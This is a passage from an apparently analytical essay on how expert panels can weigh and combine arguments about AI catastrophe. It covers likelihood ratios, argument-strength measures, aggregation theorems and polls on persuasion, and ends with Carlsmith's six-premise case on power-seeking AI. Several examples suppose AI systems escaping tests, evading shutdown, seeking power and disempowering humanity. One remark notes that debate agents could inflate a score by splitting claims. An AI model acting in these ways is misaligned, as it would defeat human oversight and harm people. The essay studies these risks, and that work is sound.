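| Report from laboratory A | 5 | 5 to 99 | −1.30 | 4.8% |
| Report from laboratory B | 5 | 25 to 99 | −0.60 | 20.2% |
| Successful trial | 1/4 | 6.25 to 99 | −1.20 | 5.9% |

Now suppose laboratory B was describing the same escape as laboratory A. Anyone who has read A's report learns nothing new from B's, so B's ratio falls from 5 to 1 and the expert should end at about 1.25%. If the two escapes were different but had the same cause, a ratio of 2 might still be right for B's report, which gives about 2.5%. The judgement about overlap can therefore change the answer almost fivefold, even if the expert has judged each report correctly on its own. When many claims overlap, the expert can keep track of the overlaps with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram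 of how claims depend on one another.

Because the sum starts from a prior, it also avoids the main difficulty that Keeling raises for the additive model of decisions. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to justify an act, and sometimes both are necessary. In both situations, the verdict must be the same whichever factor is present alone. But in the additive model the two totals, *w*₁ − *w*₂ and *w*₂ − *w*₁, have opposite signs, so they can lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. A total of zero must then count either as enough to justify the act or as not enough, so the model can fit only one of the two types of case. With log-odds, an expert who starts at −2 and requires a total above 0 could be persuaded by either of two arguments of weight 2.5, or only by both of two arguments of weight 1.2.

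Bayesians differ, however, on what strength means. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford applied probability theory to everyday arguments. Pfeifer and Pankka (2017), in *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength*, group their work with approaches that usually model an argument's strength as the probability of its conclusion given its premises. On that measure, the two laboratory reports together score only about 20%, although they have multiplied the odds by 25. An irrelevant argument for something the expert already thinks 95% probable would score 95%. A panel asked how strong an argument is could answer in either sense, so whoever asks needs to specify whether they want the final probability or how much the argument changes it.

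### Why people can assign different ratios

Nair defines the likelihood ratio by one person's probabilities, so it is not a property of the evidence alone. The difficulty usually lies in the denominator, which is the probability of the evidence if there is no catastrophe. "No catastrophe by 2050" covers very different futures, and the probability depends on which of them a person expects.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, agree that an AI system has an 80% chance of escaping in a test if a catastrophe is coming, a 60% chance if AI becomes powerful but people keep control of it, and a 10% chance if progress stalls. They disagree only about how likely progress is to stall if no catastrophe is coming. Anna thinks the chance is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. For Anna, the probability of an escape if no catastrophe is coming is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, so her likelihood ratio is 80% / 20%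 = 4. For Ben, that probability is 50%, so his ratio is 1.6. If both start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, an escape raises Anna's to 3.9% and Ben's to 1.6%.

The same information can support a hypothesis for one person and count against it for another. If two experts fully accept a new calculation that puts a risk at 2%, the one who began at 0.1% multiplies the odds by about 20, while the one who began at 10% cuts them to less than a fifth. Nair considers a case of this kind, due to John Hawthorne, the most worrying of several counterexamples, but thinks the theory is tenable despite it.

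Nair also proves that, in all but the simplest cases, a complete set of weights, covering every hypothesis and every possible piece of evidence, determines a person's probabilities. So two experts with different probabilities can agree about the weight of one report or several, but not about every weight in the set.

### Arguments that contain no new observation

Many arguments about catastrophe contain no facts that are new to the listener. Gowers, for example, had relied on the idea that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. Someone might reply that a system can be dangerous if it pursues almost any goal effectively and people are in its way, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. This reply could reasonably change his mind, even though it cites no experiment and only draws out what follows from things he may already have believed.

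The Bayesian model cannot represent such a change. Under the axioms of probability, a logical truth has a probability of 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight is zero. The same is true of anything that follows from what a person is already certain of. If the premises are uncertain and a person gives them a joint probability of 30%, that person must give at least 30% to whatever follows from them, even before hearing the argument. The model therefore describes someone who has already drawn every consequence of their beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical learning, and Nair lists it among the known difficulties of Bayesian theories of evidence.

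One way around the problem is to treat the existence of the argument as the observation. An expert would then estimate how much more often people find arguments this persuasive for true conclusions than for false ones. If people would find a persuasive case for a danger nine times in ten when the danger is real, and three times in ten when it is not, the ratio is 3. But nobody has counted such cases, and people who search hard for arguments on one side will probably find some whether or not that side is right. The ratio therefore depends on how people searched as well as on how good the argument is.

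How far an argument moves an expert also depends on when the expert first met it. An expert who thought it through years ago may have settled on a credence of 5% partly because of it, so applying the ratio again would count the argument twice. Someone who has just read it should apply the ratio once. Two panel members can therefore answer "how far does this argument move you?" differently while agreeing on the argument's strength.

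### Strength calculated from the structure of an argument

Computer scientists who study argumentation often start from how an argument is built. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (Spaans, 2021) gives every premise and every inference a weight between 0 and 1. Definitions and logically valid steps have a weight of 1. The step from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly" might have a weight of 0.95, because most birds fly, and the step to "Tweety is yellow" might have a weight of 0.05. A rule then combines the weights into the strength of the whole argument.

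Here is a small argument with the same structure and weights as one that Spaans works through:

- Developers are racing each other (certain, weight 1).
- Therefore they will release an AI system that they cannot control (uncertain step, weight 1/4).
- Nobody could shut down such a system (uncertain premise, weight 1/2).
- Therefore developers will release a system that they cannot control and nobody can shut down (valid step, weight 1).

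The product rule multiplies all the weights and gives 1/8. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest weight, which is 1/4. Spaans mentions two other rules that meet the paper's conditions for a well-behaved method, which give this argument strengths of 1/5 and 0.

The choice of rule can also change which of two arguments is stronger. An argument with a single uncertain premise of weight 1/5 is stronger than this one under the product rule (0.2 to 0.125) but weaker under the weakest-link rule (0.2 to 0.25). The difference between the rules is larger for long arguments. An argument with ten steps of weight 0.9 has a strength of 0.35 under the product rule and 0.9 under the weakest-link rule.

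Spaans compares the rules against 13 principles, including that an uncertain inference should leave an argument weaker than the arguments it starts from. The product rule satisfies 12 of them and the weakest-link rule nine. But the principles only describe what seems desirable in a measure of strength, so satisfying more of them doesn't show that the product rule is correct. If the weights are probabilities, two claims with weights of 1/4 and 1/2 are both true with a probability between 0 and 1/4. It is 1/8 (the product) if they are independent, 1/4 (the weakest link) if the less probable claim is true only when the other is, and 0 if they exclude each other. The rules therefore correspond to different assumptions about how the claims are related, and only someone who knows the subject can choose between them.

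Arguments also attack one another, and computer scientists have several methods for deciding which to accept. Suppose an argument faces an objection, and the objection faces an unanswered rejoinder. Under Phan Minh Dung's well-known method, we accept the rejoinder, reject the objection and fully restore the original argument. A graded method, which Spaans also describes, divides an argument's starting strength by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers. If all three arguments start at 1, the rejoinder stays at 1, the objection falls to 1/2 and the original argument ends at 2/3. The graded method would suit the layers of argument that Gowers describes, but we can use the 2/3 only to rank the argument against others scored the same way, not as a probability.

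### Strength from probability bounds

Pfeifer and Pankka doubt that we can always condition on an argument's premises, because many premises have the form "if A, then C". They take such a premise to express the probability of C given A, and there is no satisfactory account of what it means to learn a conditional probability as though it were an event. Instead, they assign probabilities to the premises and calculate the lowest and highest probabilities the conclusion could have.

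Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of a powerful AI system, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 5%. It could be as high as 95%, because the premises do not cover the 90% of cases in which developers keep control. Pfeifer's measure combines how narrow the range is with how high it lies:

strength = (1 − width of the range) × midpoint of the range

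For a range from 5% to 95%, the strength is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the expert adds that there will certainly be no catastrophe as long as developers keep control, the probability becomes exactly 5%, and the strength is 1 × 0.05, which is also 0.05. An argument that leaves the risk almost entirely open therefore gets the same score as one that determines it precisely. When we score the same arguments for the opposite conclusion, that there will be no catastrophe, the open argument again gets 0.05 but the precise one gets 0.95. For rare events, a single score can be misleading, and reporting the range is more informative.

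Pfeifer and Pankka tested the measure on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both preferences. The measure predicts both. It gives the argument for betting on red a strength of 0.33, against 0.11 for black, and the argument for "black or yellow" 0.67, against 0.22 for "red or yellow". Of 60 Finnish-speaking students, 72% made both predicted choices.

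The same students also rated each argument from 0 to 10, and these ratings fit the measure less closely. The argument for "red or yellow" averaged 5.8 and the argument for red 5.2, although the measure puts red higher. That difference may be noise. The ratings also varied widely between students, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.6 points, although everyone was judging bets on the same urn.

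### A debate system with one scale

A recent system puts every part of an argument on the same scale from 0 to 1. In Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, several AI agents defend rival positions on questions that have no agreed answer. Each agent gives a strength to its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The agents then challenge one another. Another AI program, the adjudicator, judges each exchange, and an agent that loses one must lower its strengths. The strength of the whole position is

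average strength of its claims × *n* / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of claims. A position with a single claim can never score above 0.5, and one with nine claims averaging 0.8 scores 0.72.

Giovannelli and Kent say we can read the strengths of the parts as credences, but the total is not a probability. If one agent has nine claims for a thesis, another has nine for its denial, and each set averages 0.8, both positions score 0.72. Having more claims also raises the score, so an agent could gain by splitting one claim into two, unless an opponent noticed.

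Giovannelli and Kent also changed the standards that the adjudicator applied. In debates on whether free will exists, with ten runs for each setting, an empiricist agent did better than a supernaturalist one when the adjudicator used logic alone or logic with duty-based ethics. The supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator used duty-based ethics alone. All the agents ran on o4-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and duty-based ethics is an odd standard for a question about free will. Still, a strength of 0.7 meant something different under each standard, even though every run used the same scale.

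### What each model needs and what it yields

| Model | What someone must supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Additive weights | A ratio-scale weight for each reason that does not overlap with the others | Which side wins, but no probability |
| Log likelihood ratio | A prior, a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and a judgement of how the evidence overlaps | A probability |
| Structural weights (Spaans) | A weight for every premise and step, and a combination rule | An order of arguments, or a probability if the weights are probabilities and the rule fits how they are related |
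| Probability bounds (Pfeifer and Pankka) | Probabilities for the premises | A range of probabilities, and a score that gives only an order |
| Debate system (Giovannelli and Kent) | Strengths for all parts of each position, and standards for judging exchanges | An order of positions |

Every model here that yields a probability also needs probabilities as input, so none of them can turn "strong" or "weak" into a number by itself. The log likelihood ratio can still help a panel locate its disagreements. If one expert puts the risk at 2% and another at 10%, their odds differ by a factor of about 5.4. The whole gap could come from their priors, from an argument that only one of them gives any weight, or from two arguments that one expert treats as separate and the other treats as the same argument in different words. The panel can find out which by asking each expert for their prior, their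 likelihood ratios and which arguments they think overlap, as well as their final probability.

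## Whether experts' weights can be put on one scale

Many experts would find it hard to give a likelihood ratio for an argument but easy to grade it, say from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Suppose expert A grades the case for expecting a catastrophe at 3 and the case against at 2, while expert B gives them 1 and 3. The totals are 4 for and 5 against, so the panel leans against. If A writes 10 instead of 3 for the top grade, the totals become 11 for and 5 against, and the panel leans towards expecting a catastrophe, even though neither expert has changed their mind about which case is stronger.

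The new label gives A most of the influence, because an expert whose grades are far apart changes the difference between the totals more than one whose grades are close together. A common remedy is to rescale each expert's grades to the same average and spread. In this example, each expert's higher grade becomes +1 and the lower −1, whichever number A writes, so the panel is tied. But rescaling assumes that every expert sees equally large differences between the arguments. If A finds one side overwhelming and B is nearly indifferent, rescaling discards that information.

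### What rankings alone can settle

The panel could instead ignore the numbers and use only each expert's rankings, but Stegenga (2011) shows in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* that this has a drawback. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Stegenga replaces the voters with kinds of evidence and the candidates with hypotheses. Each kind of evidence gives a ranking of the hypotheses by how strongly it supports them.

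Majority rule can fail to rank three possible futures: an AI catastrophe, powerful AI that people control, and stalled progress. Laboratory tests might support catastrophe most, then control, then stalled progress. Economic data might support control most, then stalled progress, then catastrophe. The history of technology might support stalled progress most, then catastrophe, then control. Two of the three kinds of evidence then favour catastrophe over control, two favour control over stalled progress, and two favour stalled progress over catastrophe, so no future beats both of the others.

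Other rules avoid the circle but break one of Stegenga's conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every kind of evidence supports one hypothesis more than another, so does the combined ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single kind of evidence always determines the result.
- **Independence:** the combined order of two hypotheses depends only on how each kind of evidence orders those two.
- **Ordered output:** whatever the separate rankings are, the rule produces a complete ranking without circles.

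No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses. Stegenga's proof starts with a hypothesis that every kind of evidence ranks last, then moves it to the top of one ranking at a time. Unanimity puts the hypothesis last in the combined ranking at the start and first at the end. The other conditions prevent it from ever being in the middle, so the change in one kind of evidence's ranking must move it straight from last to first. Stegenga then shows that this kind of evidence determines the combined order of every pair that excludes the moved hypothesis, and finally of all pairs, which makes it a dictator.

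The theorem does not apply to two hypotheses, so a panel that asks only whether there will be a catastrophe by 2050 can use majority rule. But a five-to-four majority of arguments does not give a probability, and it counts a weak argument as much as a strong one. Majority rule can also give inconsistent results when the panel votes on several connected claims, a problem discussed in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2004). Suppose one expert thinks that someone will build superintelligent AI and that its makers would lose control of it. A second accepts only the first claim, and a third accepts only the second. Each claim has a majority, yet two of the three experts reject the conclusion that both are true.

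The theorem's importance depends largely on the independence condition, which also prevents the rule from using information about how much more one hypothesis is supported than another. Stegenga accepts that the theorem would not apply if we could measure support on an absolute scale, for example with likelihood ratios. He argues that we cannot do this in much of science, because equally rational ways of weighing the quality and relevance of evidence lead to different likelihoods.

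The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when each voter has a numerical scale but nobody can compare one voter's scale with another's, as is the case with experts A and B.

Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that combining evidence differs from combining votes in ways that make the theorem a distraction. One of Stegenga's own examples supports this. One doctor tells you that she is giving a patient drug X, which helps such patients, and another tells you that she is giving the same patient drug Y, which also helps. Each report alone makes it more likely that the patient will live, but you know that the two drugs together are lethal. Even unanimity fails here, because what one piece of evidence shows can depend on another, and votes do not interact in this way. The theorem is therefore best read as showing what a panel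 gives up when it keeps only rankings, not that experts cannot share a scale.

### Benchmark cases

One way to compare two people's grades is to have both grade the same examples. Gary King and colleagues (2004) tried this in surveys that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than the Mexican respondents did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Respondents also read short descriptions of fictional people with varying amounts of say, and rated how much say each one had. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, the order of the two countries reversed.

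A panel could do the same with arguments. Suppose A grades an argument at 2 and B grades it at 4, on a scale from 1 to 5. If A also gave a benchmark argument a 2 and B gave it a 4, then both think the new argument is about as strong as the benchmark, and their grades differ only because they use the scale differently. Fischer's band allows for the weightlifter in this way, and comparing grades on a benchmark would also have shown that A's 10 meant no more than a 3.

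The method assumes that both experts find the benchmark equally strong. That is reasonable for a description of a villager whose complaints the authorities ignore, but less so for an argument about AI. If the benchmark is the argument that competition tempts developers to cut corners, A may find it much stronger than B does, and matching their grades would hide that disagreement.

A panel can have experts grade arguments against benchmarks whose strength is known. A medical test that is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it has a likelihood ratio of 10, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10. Once experts learn this, a grade of "as strong as this test" means the same thing to all of them. They still have to judge, without help from the benchmark, whether an argument about AI escaping human control deserves that grade.

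### Words with fixed numbers

People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls that he had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

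The CIA later published a survey of how analysts and the policy officers who read their work understood such phrases. Both groups put "unlikely" at 20%, but analysts put "highly likely" at 90% and policy officers at 80%. Answers varied more for expressions of time. Of those who answered, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five.

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now gives a probability range for each of seven such phrases: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). The UN's climate panel has a similar list.

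Publishing a list of phrases and their ranges does little unless readers see the ranges as they read. In an online experiment with 924 participants, only 32% of readings matched the directive's ranges when people saw the phrases alone. A click-to-open table made no substantial difference. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised the share to 66%, which still left about a third of readings outside the range.

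The directive's ranges are also too coarse for catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, which falls in the range labelled "almost no chance". Its estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is below the lowest range, as is one in a million, so the scale doesn't distinguish the two. The directive also grades how probable an event is, whereas a panel comparing arguments needs words for how far each one changes the probability.

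Forensic scientists have such words. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes gives an example scale that links each phrase to a likelihood ratio. The last column here shows the probability that someone who starts at 1% would reach after seeing evidence of each grade.

| Support for the hypothesis | Likelihood ratio | Probability after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
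| Weak | 2–10 | 2–9% |
| Moderate | 10–100 | 9–50% |
| Moderately strong | 100–1,000 | 50–91% |
| Strong | 1,000–10,000 | 91–99% |
| Very strong | 10,000–1,000,000 | 99–99.99% |
| Extremely strong | Above 1,000,000 | Above 99.99% |

On this scale, all the likelihood ratios above 1 in the earlier examples about AI escaping its controls count as weak. Most arguments about catastrophe would probably fall in the same grade, so a panel would need finer divisions at the bottom. The range of a single grade also widens quickly as arguments accumulate. Five independent "weak" arguments multiply the odds by between 32 and 100,000, which raises a probability of 1% to somewhere between 24% and 99.9%.

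Even people who know the scale can misread it. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) found that when a forensic expert described evidence as weak support for guilt, some readers became less inclined to think the suspect guilty. They seem to have taken "weak" to mean the expert had expected something better. A panel member who hears that an argument gives "weak support" for catastrophe might react the same way, although the phrase should at least double the odds.

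The forensic scale works best where scientists can count how often the evidence occurs. If one person in 10,000 has a certain DNA profile, a match is about 10,000 times as probable if the suspect left the sample as if a random stranger did. Experts on catastrophic risk can't count how often an argument would look this convincing in worlds where the danger is not real. The scale still gives "moderate" a fixed meaning, so two experts who choose different grades know that they disagree, but it doesn't determine which grade either should choose.

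### Grades without numbers

Some methods try to combine grades without turning them into numbers. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed one for elections, called majority judgment. Voters grade each candidate in everyday words, from "excellent" down to "to reject", and each candidate receives the median grade (the lower of the two middle ones if the number of voters is even). In 2007 they tried it with about 1,700 voters in the French town of Orsay during a presidential election. François Bayrou, Ségolène Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy all had a median grade of "good". Bayrou, who came third in the official first round, won on the tie-breaking rule because more voters graded him above "good" than below it, while the reverse was true of the other two.

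The median solves the problem of experts A and B. With only two grades, the lower one is the result. The case for catastrophe has grades of 3 and 1, so its result is 1, and the case against has grades of 2 and 3, so its result is 2. If A writes 10 instead of 3, both results stay the same. Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to this method, because the experts supply grades and not just rankings, and an argument's grade doesn't depend on which other arguments the panel considers.

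But Balinski and Laraki's method needs a common language of grades. If A's "strong" is what B would call "moderate", the median combines grades that mean different things, and no one can tell from the result. French voters have long experience of school marks and politicians, and they can learn from one another how people use words like "good". Fischer's case for shared grades relied on the same kind of experience, which experts on unprecedented events lack.

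The panel also learns little about the conclusion from the median. If four arguments for it and six against have a median grade of "moderate", the panel still doesn't know how many moderate arguments it takes to outweigh a strong one, which is the problem in Fischer's example.

### Comparing arguments in pairs

Experts can avoid grades altogether by saying only which of two arguments is stronger. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a scale from such comparisons. He assumed that the felt strength of a thing varies a little from one occasion to the next, so people will nearly always agree about two things that are far apart and often disagree about two that are close. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler version in 1952. Each argument has a strength, and

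P(X judged stronger than Y) = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

where *x* and *y* are the strengths of X and Y. If 75% of comparisons favour X over Y, then X is three times as strong. If 75% also favour Y over Z, then X should be nine times as strong as Z, and 90% of comparisons should favour X over Z. A panel can check this prediction. If only 60% favour X over Z, the three arguments do not fit on one scale.

Paired comparisons solve the weightlifter problem completely, because how readily someone calls a thing heavy no longer affects the result. They can also show whether experts rank arguments in different orders. Suppose half of a panel always finds the hope of gradual progress more persuasive than the fear of having no second chance, and the other half always finds the reverse. The model, fitted to the whole panel, would give the two arguments equal strength, which nobody on the panel believes. Fitting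 it to each half separately would reveal the split.

The model's strength scores do not yet measure evidential strength, though. Their unit depends on how consistently people choose between arguments. If every expert thinks that X is slightly stronger than Y, then 100% of comparisons favour X, and the model rates X as infinitely stronger. The scale also has no fixed zero, since doubling every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so it cannot show whether even the best argument should change anyone's view. Adding benchmarks with known likelihood ratios, such as medical tests, to the comparisons could supply a unit and a zero, provided that experts can compare them with arguments about AI.

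Comparison may help with probabilities as well as with arguments. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests it for very unlikely events. The economist Ezra Karger tried this informally on his interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. She first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. When Karger told her that about one in 300,000 dies of lightning, she decided that stings were more common and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The figure he had in mind was about one in 50,000. He said he did not yet know whether such comparisons help on average.

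### How far single arguments move people

A more direct way to measure an argument's weight is to ask for a probability, present the argument and ask again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls from 2024 that used this method with about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

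In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split this uneven would still happen roughly one time in fifteen, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments moved people in the intended direction. The average change also doesn't account for where people started. A rise of 1.3 points from 1% more than doubles the odds, but from 11%, the median first answer, it multiplies them by only 1.13.

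One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, and only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3, and with about 45 people for each argument, the exact order could easily be due to chance. Still, if ratings measured the strength of the case for AI risk, the control should have been rated clearly lowest.

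Individuals' ratings did not match their changes in probability well either. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Someone can find an argument well made and still reject its conclusion, so a panel that asks how "compelling" an argument is may be measuring something other than its weight.

The material presented with an argument affected estimates more than the choice of argument did. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This could be a rational response to the counterarguments, but it means that the first poll measured the combined effect of each argument and its counterarguments. The argument from expert opinion raised estimates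 least. It included the claim that experts give extinction "substantial credence", for example 5%, and a reader commenting on the AI Impacts post suggested that people with higher estimates may have moved towards that figure. Learning that experts say 5% gives someone who starts at 20% a reason to lower their estimate.

AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and members of the public answering in a few minutes may behave quite differently from experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study at Harvard, gives some idea of how familiarity changes the result. It surveyed the audience at an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. The survey asked for the probability of extinction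 or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who did not, so different starting points don't explain why some moved further than others. Those who knew the arguments had presumably already taken them into account. A newcomer's change reflects the weight of the arguments, but perhaps also deference to a confident speaker and some pressure to give the answer that seemed expected.

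The sample was small and self-selected, and the drop in two experts' estimates could be noise. But the pattern makes it harder to use changes in probability as a measure of weight. The people best qualified to judge an argument about catastrophe have usually heard it before, so a before-and-after test works worst on them. They would have to imagine what they would believe if they had never heard the argument, which is much harder than reporting what they believe now.

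### A change of response format

People can give numerical answers to the same question without using a common scale. The clearest evidence comes from a public survey that accompanied the forecasting tournament in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, where specialists and superforecasters debated such risks. The tournament report gives median estimates from 912 college graduates of a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, which lie between the medians of the superforecasters and the specialists.

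The organisers then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People answered by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, a change far larger than the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

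The survey replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added examples at the same time, so its results cannot show which change mattered more. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger describes a further survey in which the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been trying to say "extremely unlikely" in whatever terms the survey offered. If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million was a credence they held before being asked.

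The ratio between the two risks changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median for all extinction was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI when people answered in percentages, and 2 times in the new format, while both medians changed by almost six orders of magnitude. Medians can hide changes in individual answers, but we would expect this result if people have a sense of the risks' relative size and little sense of their absolute size.

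AI Impacts found a milder effect of the same kind. People gave substantially lower first estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable.

By 2024 Karger and colleagues had not tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or specialists. Both groups would probably move less than the public, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many specialists had settled views. But even a hundredth of the public's 750,000-fold shift would take a specialist from 3% to about 1 in 250,000. Until somebody runs the test, a panel should use the same response format for everyone and avoid treating the level of an estimate as more reliable than the comparison between two estimates.

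### Agreement and accuracy

A panel that adopts any of these methods needs to know whether it has worked. The percentage of grades on which two experts agree is a poor guide. If both call 90% of all arguments weak and 10% strong, they will agree 82% of the time even if they grade at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

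If the two experts agree on 85% of the arguments, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two people, missing answers, and ordered grades, where confusing "weak" with "moderate" is a smaller error than confusing "weak" with "strong".

A panel should also calculate a rank correlation, which measures only how closely experts agree on the order of the arguments. Suppose one expert grades four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same argument the same grade, but their rank correlation is perfect, so the panel could use benchmarks to convert one expert's grades into the other's. If the rank correlation is low, the experts disagree about the arguments themselves, or their grades are mostly noise. Asking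 each expert to grade the same arguments again a few weeks later would help show which.

Intelligence analysis offers a partial test of how well trained people agree when they grade reasoning. The ODNI has a rating scale for assessing whether analytic reports meet its standards, and van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, asks whether the method is reliable and valid. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) studied reliability by having 15 raters apply a scale based on those standards to 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Despite training, individual raters agreed poorly. Averages over groups of raters were much more reliable, so the researchers recommended at least three raters per report.

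The improvement follows from arithmetic. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so the average of three raters who each have a reliability of 0.4 has a reliability of 0.67. This means that a second group of three similar raters would produce similar averages. It doesn't mean that individual raters agree more with each other, or that the averages are right.

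Agreement can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Trainers who correct people's grades on benchmark cases will teach them the trainers' own opinions along with the scale. A list of examples can also bias people's answers. If everyone picks the lowest number on it, they will agree perfectly, but their agreement will reflect only who wrote the list. On short-range questions, results would eventually expose the error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that existential risk offers only slow feedback about accuracy, so a panel could agree on a wrong answer for decades.

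Panels can test graders on questions that have known answers. They could mix arguments about AI with arguments that people made before past events, such as warnings about a financial crisis or a new disease, and see whose grades of the past arguments would have led to good forecasts. Passing this test would show that a grader can weigh arguments about events like these, but experts would have to judge whether the skill carries over to a catastrophe that has never happened, and they may well disagree.

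For unprecedented events, these methods can do much to make experts mean the same thing by a grade. They can also show how similarly experts rank the same arguments, which is the evidence that Fischer's account of shared weights lacked, but they cannot show that the weights are right. If experts rank the arguments alike, a panel has some reason to think that differences in their grades come from using the labels differently, and to translate between them. If the rankings conflict, the panel has to find out which premises the experts disagree about.

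## Splitting a judgement into premises and causes

A panel can find out which premises its members disagree on by asking each expert for the probability of every premise, instead of one verdict on the whole argument. Forecasters call this decomposition. It replaces grades such as "strong" with probabilities, which share a scale, so two people who each give a claim 40% should accept the same odds on it. The rules of probability also determine how to combine the answers. The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first is true.

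### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the case for concern into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. If all six are true, an "existential catastrophe" will happen by 2070. Carlsmith uses this term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity, even if large numbers of people survive it.

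| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
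| **High-impact failures:** some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his timelines on existing forecasts of AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own. He thought there would probably be incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities would help with many tasks. But he left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without these abilities.

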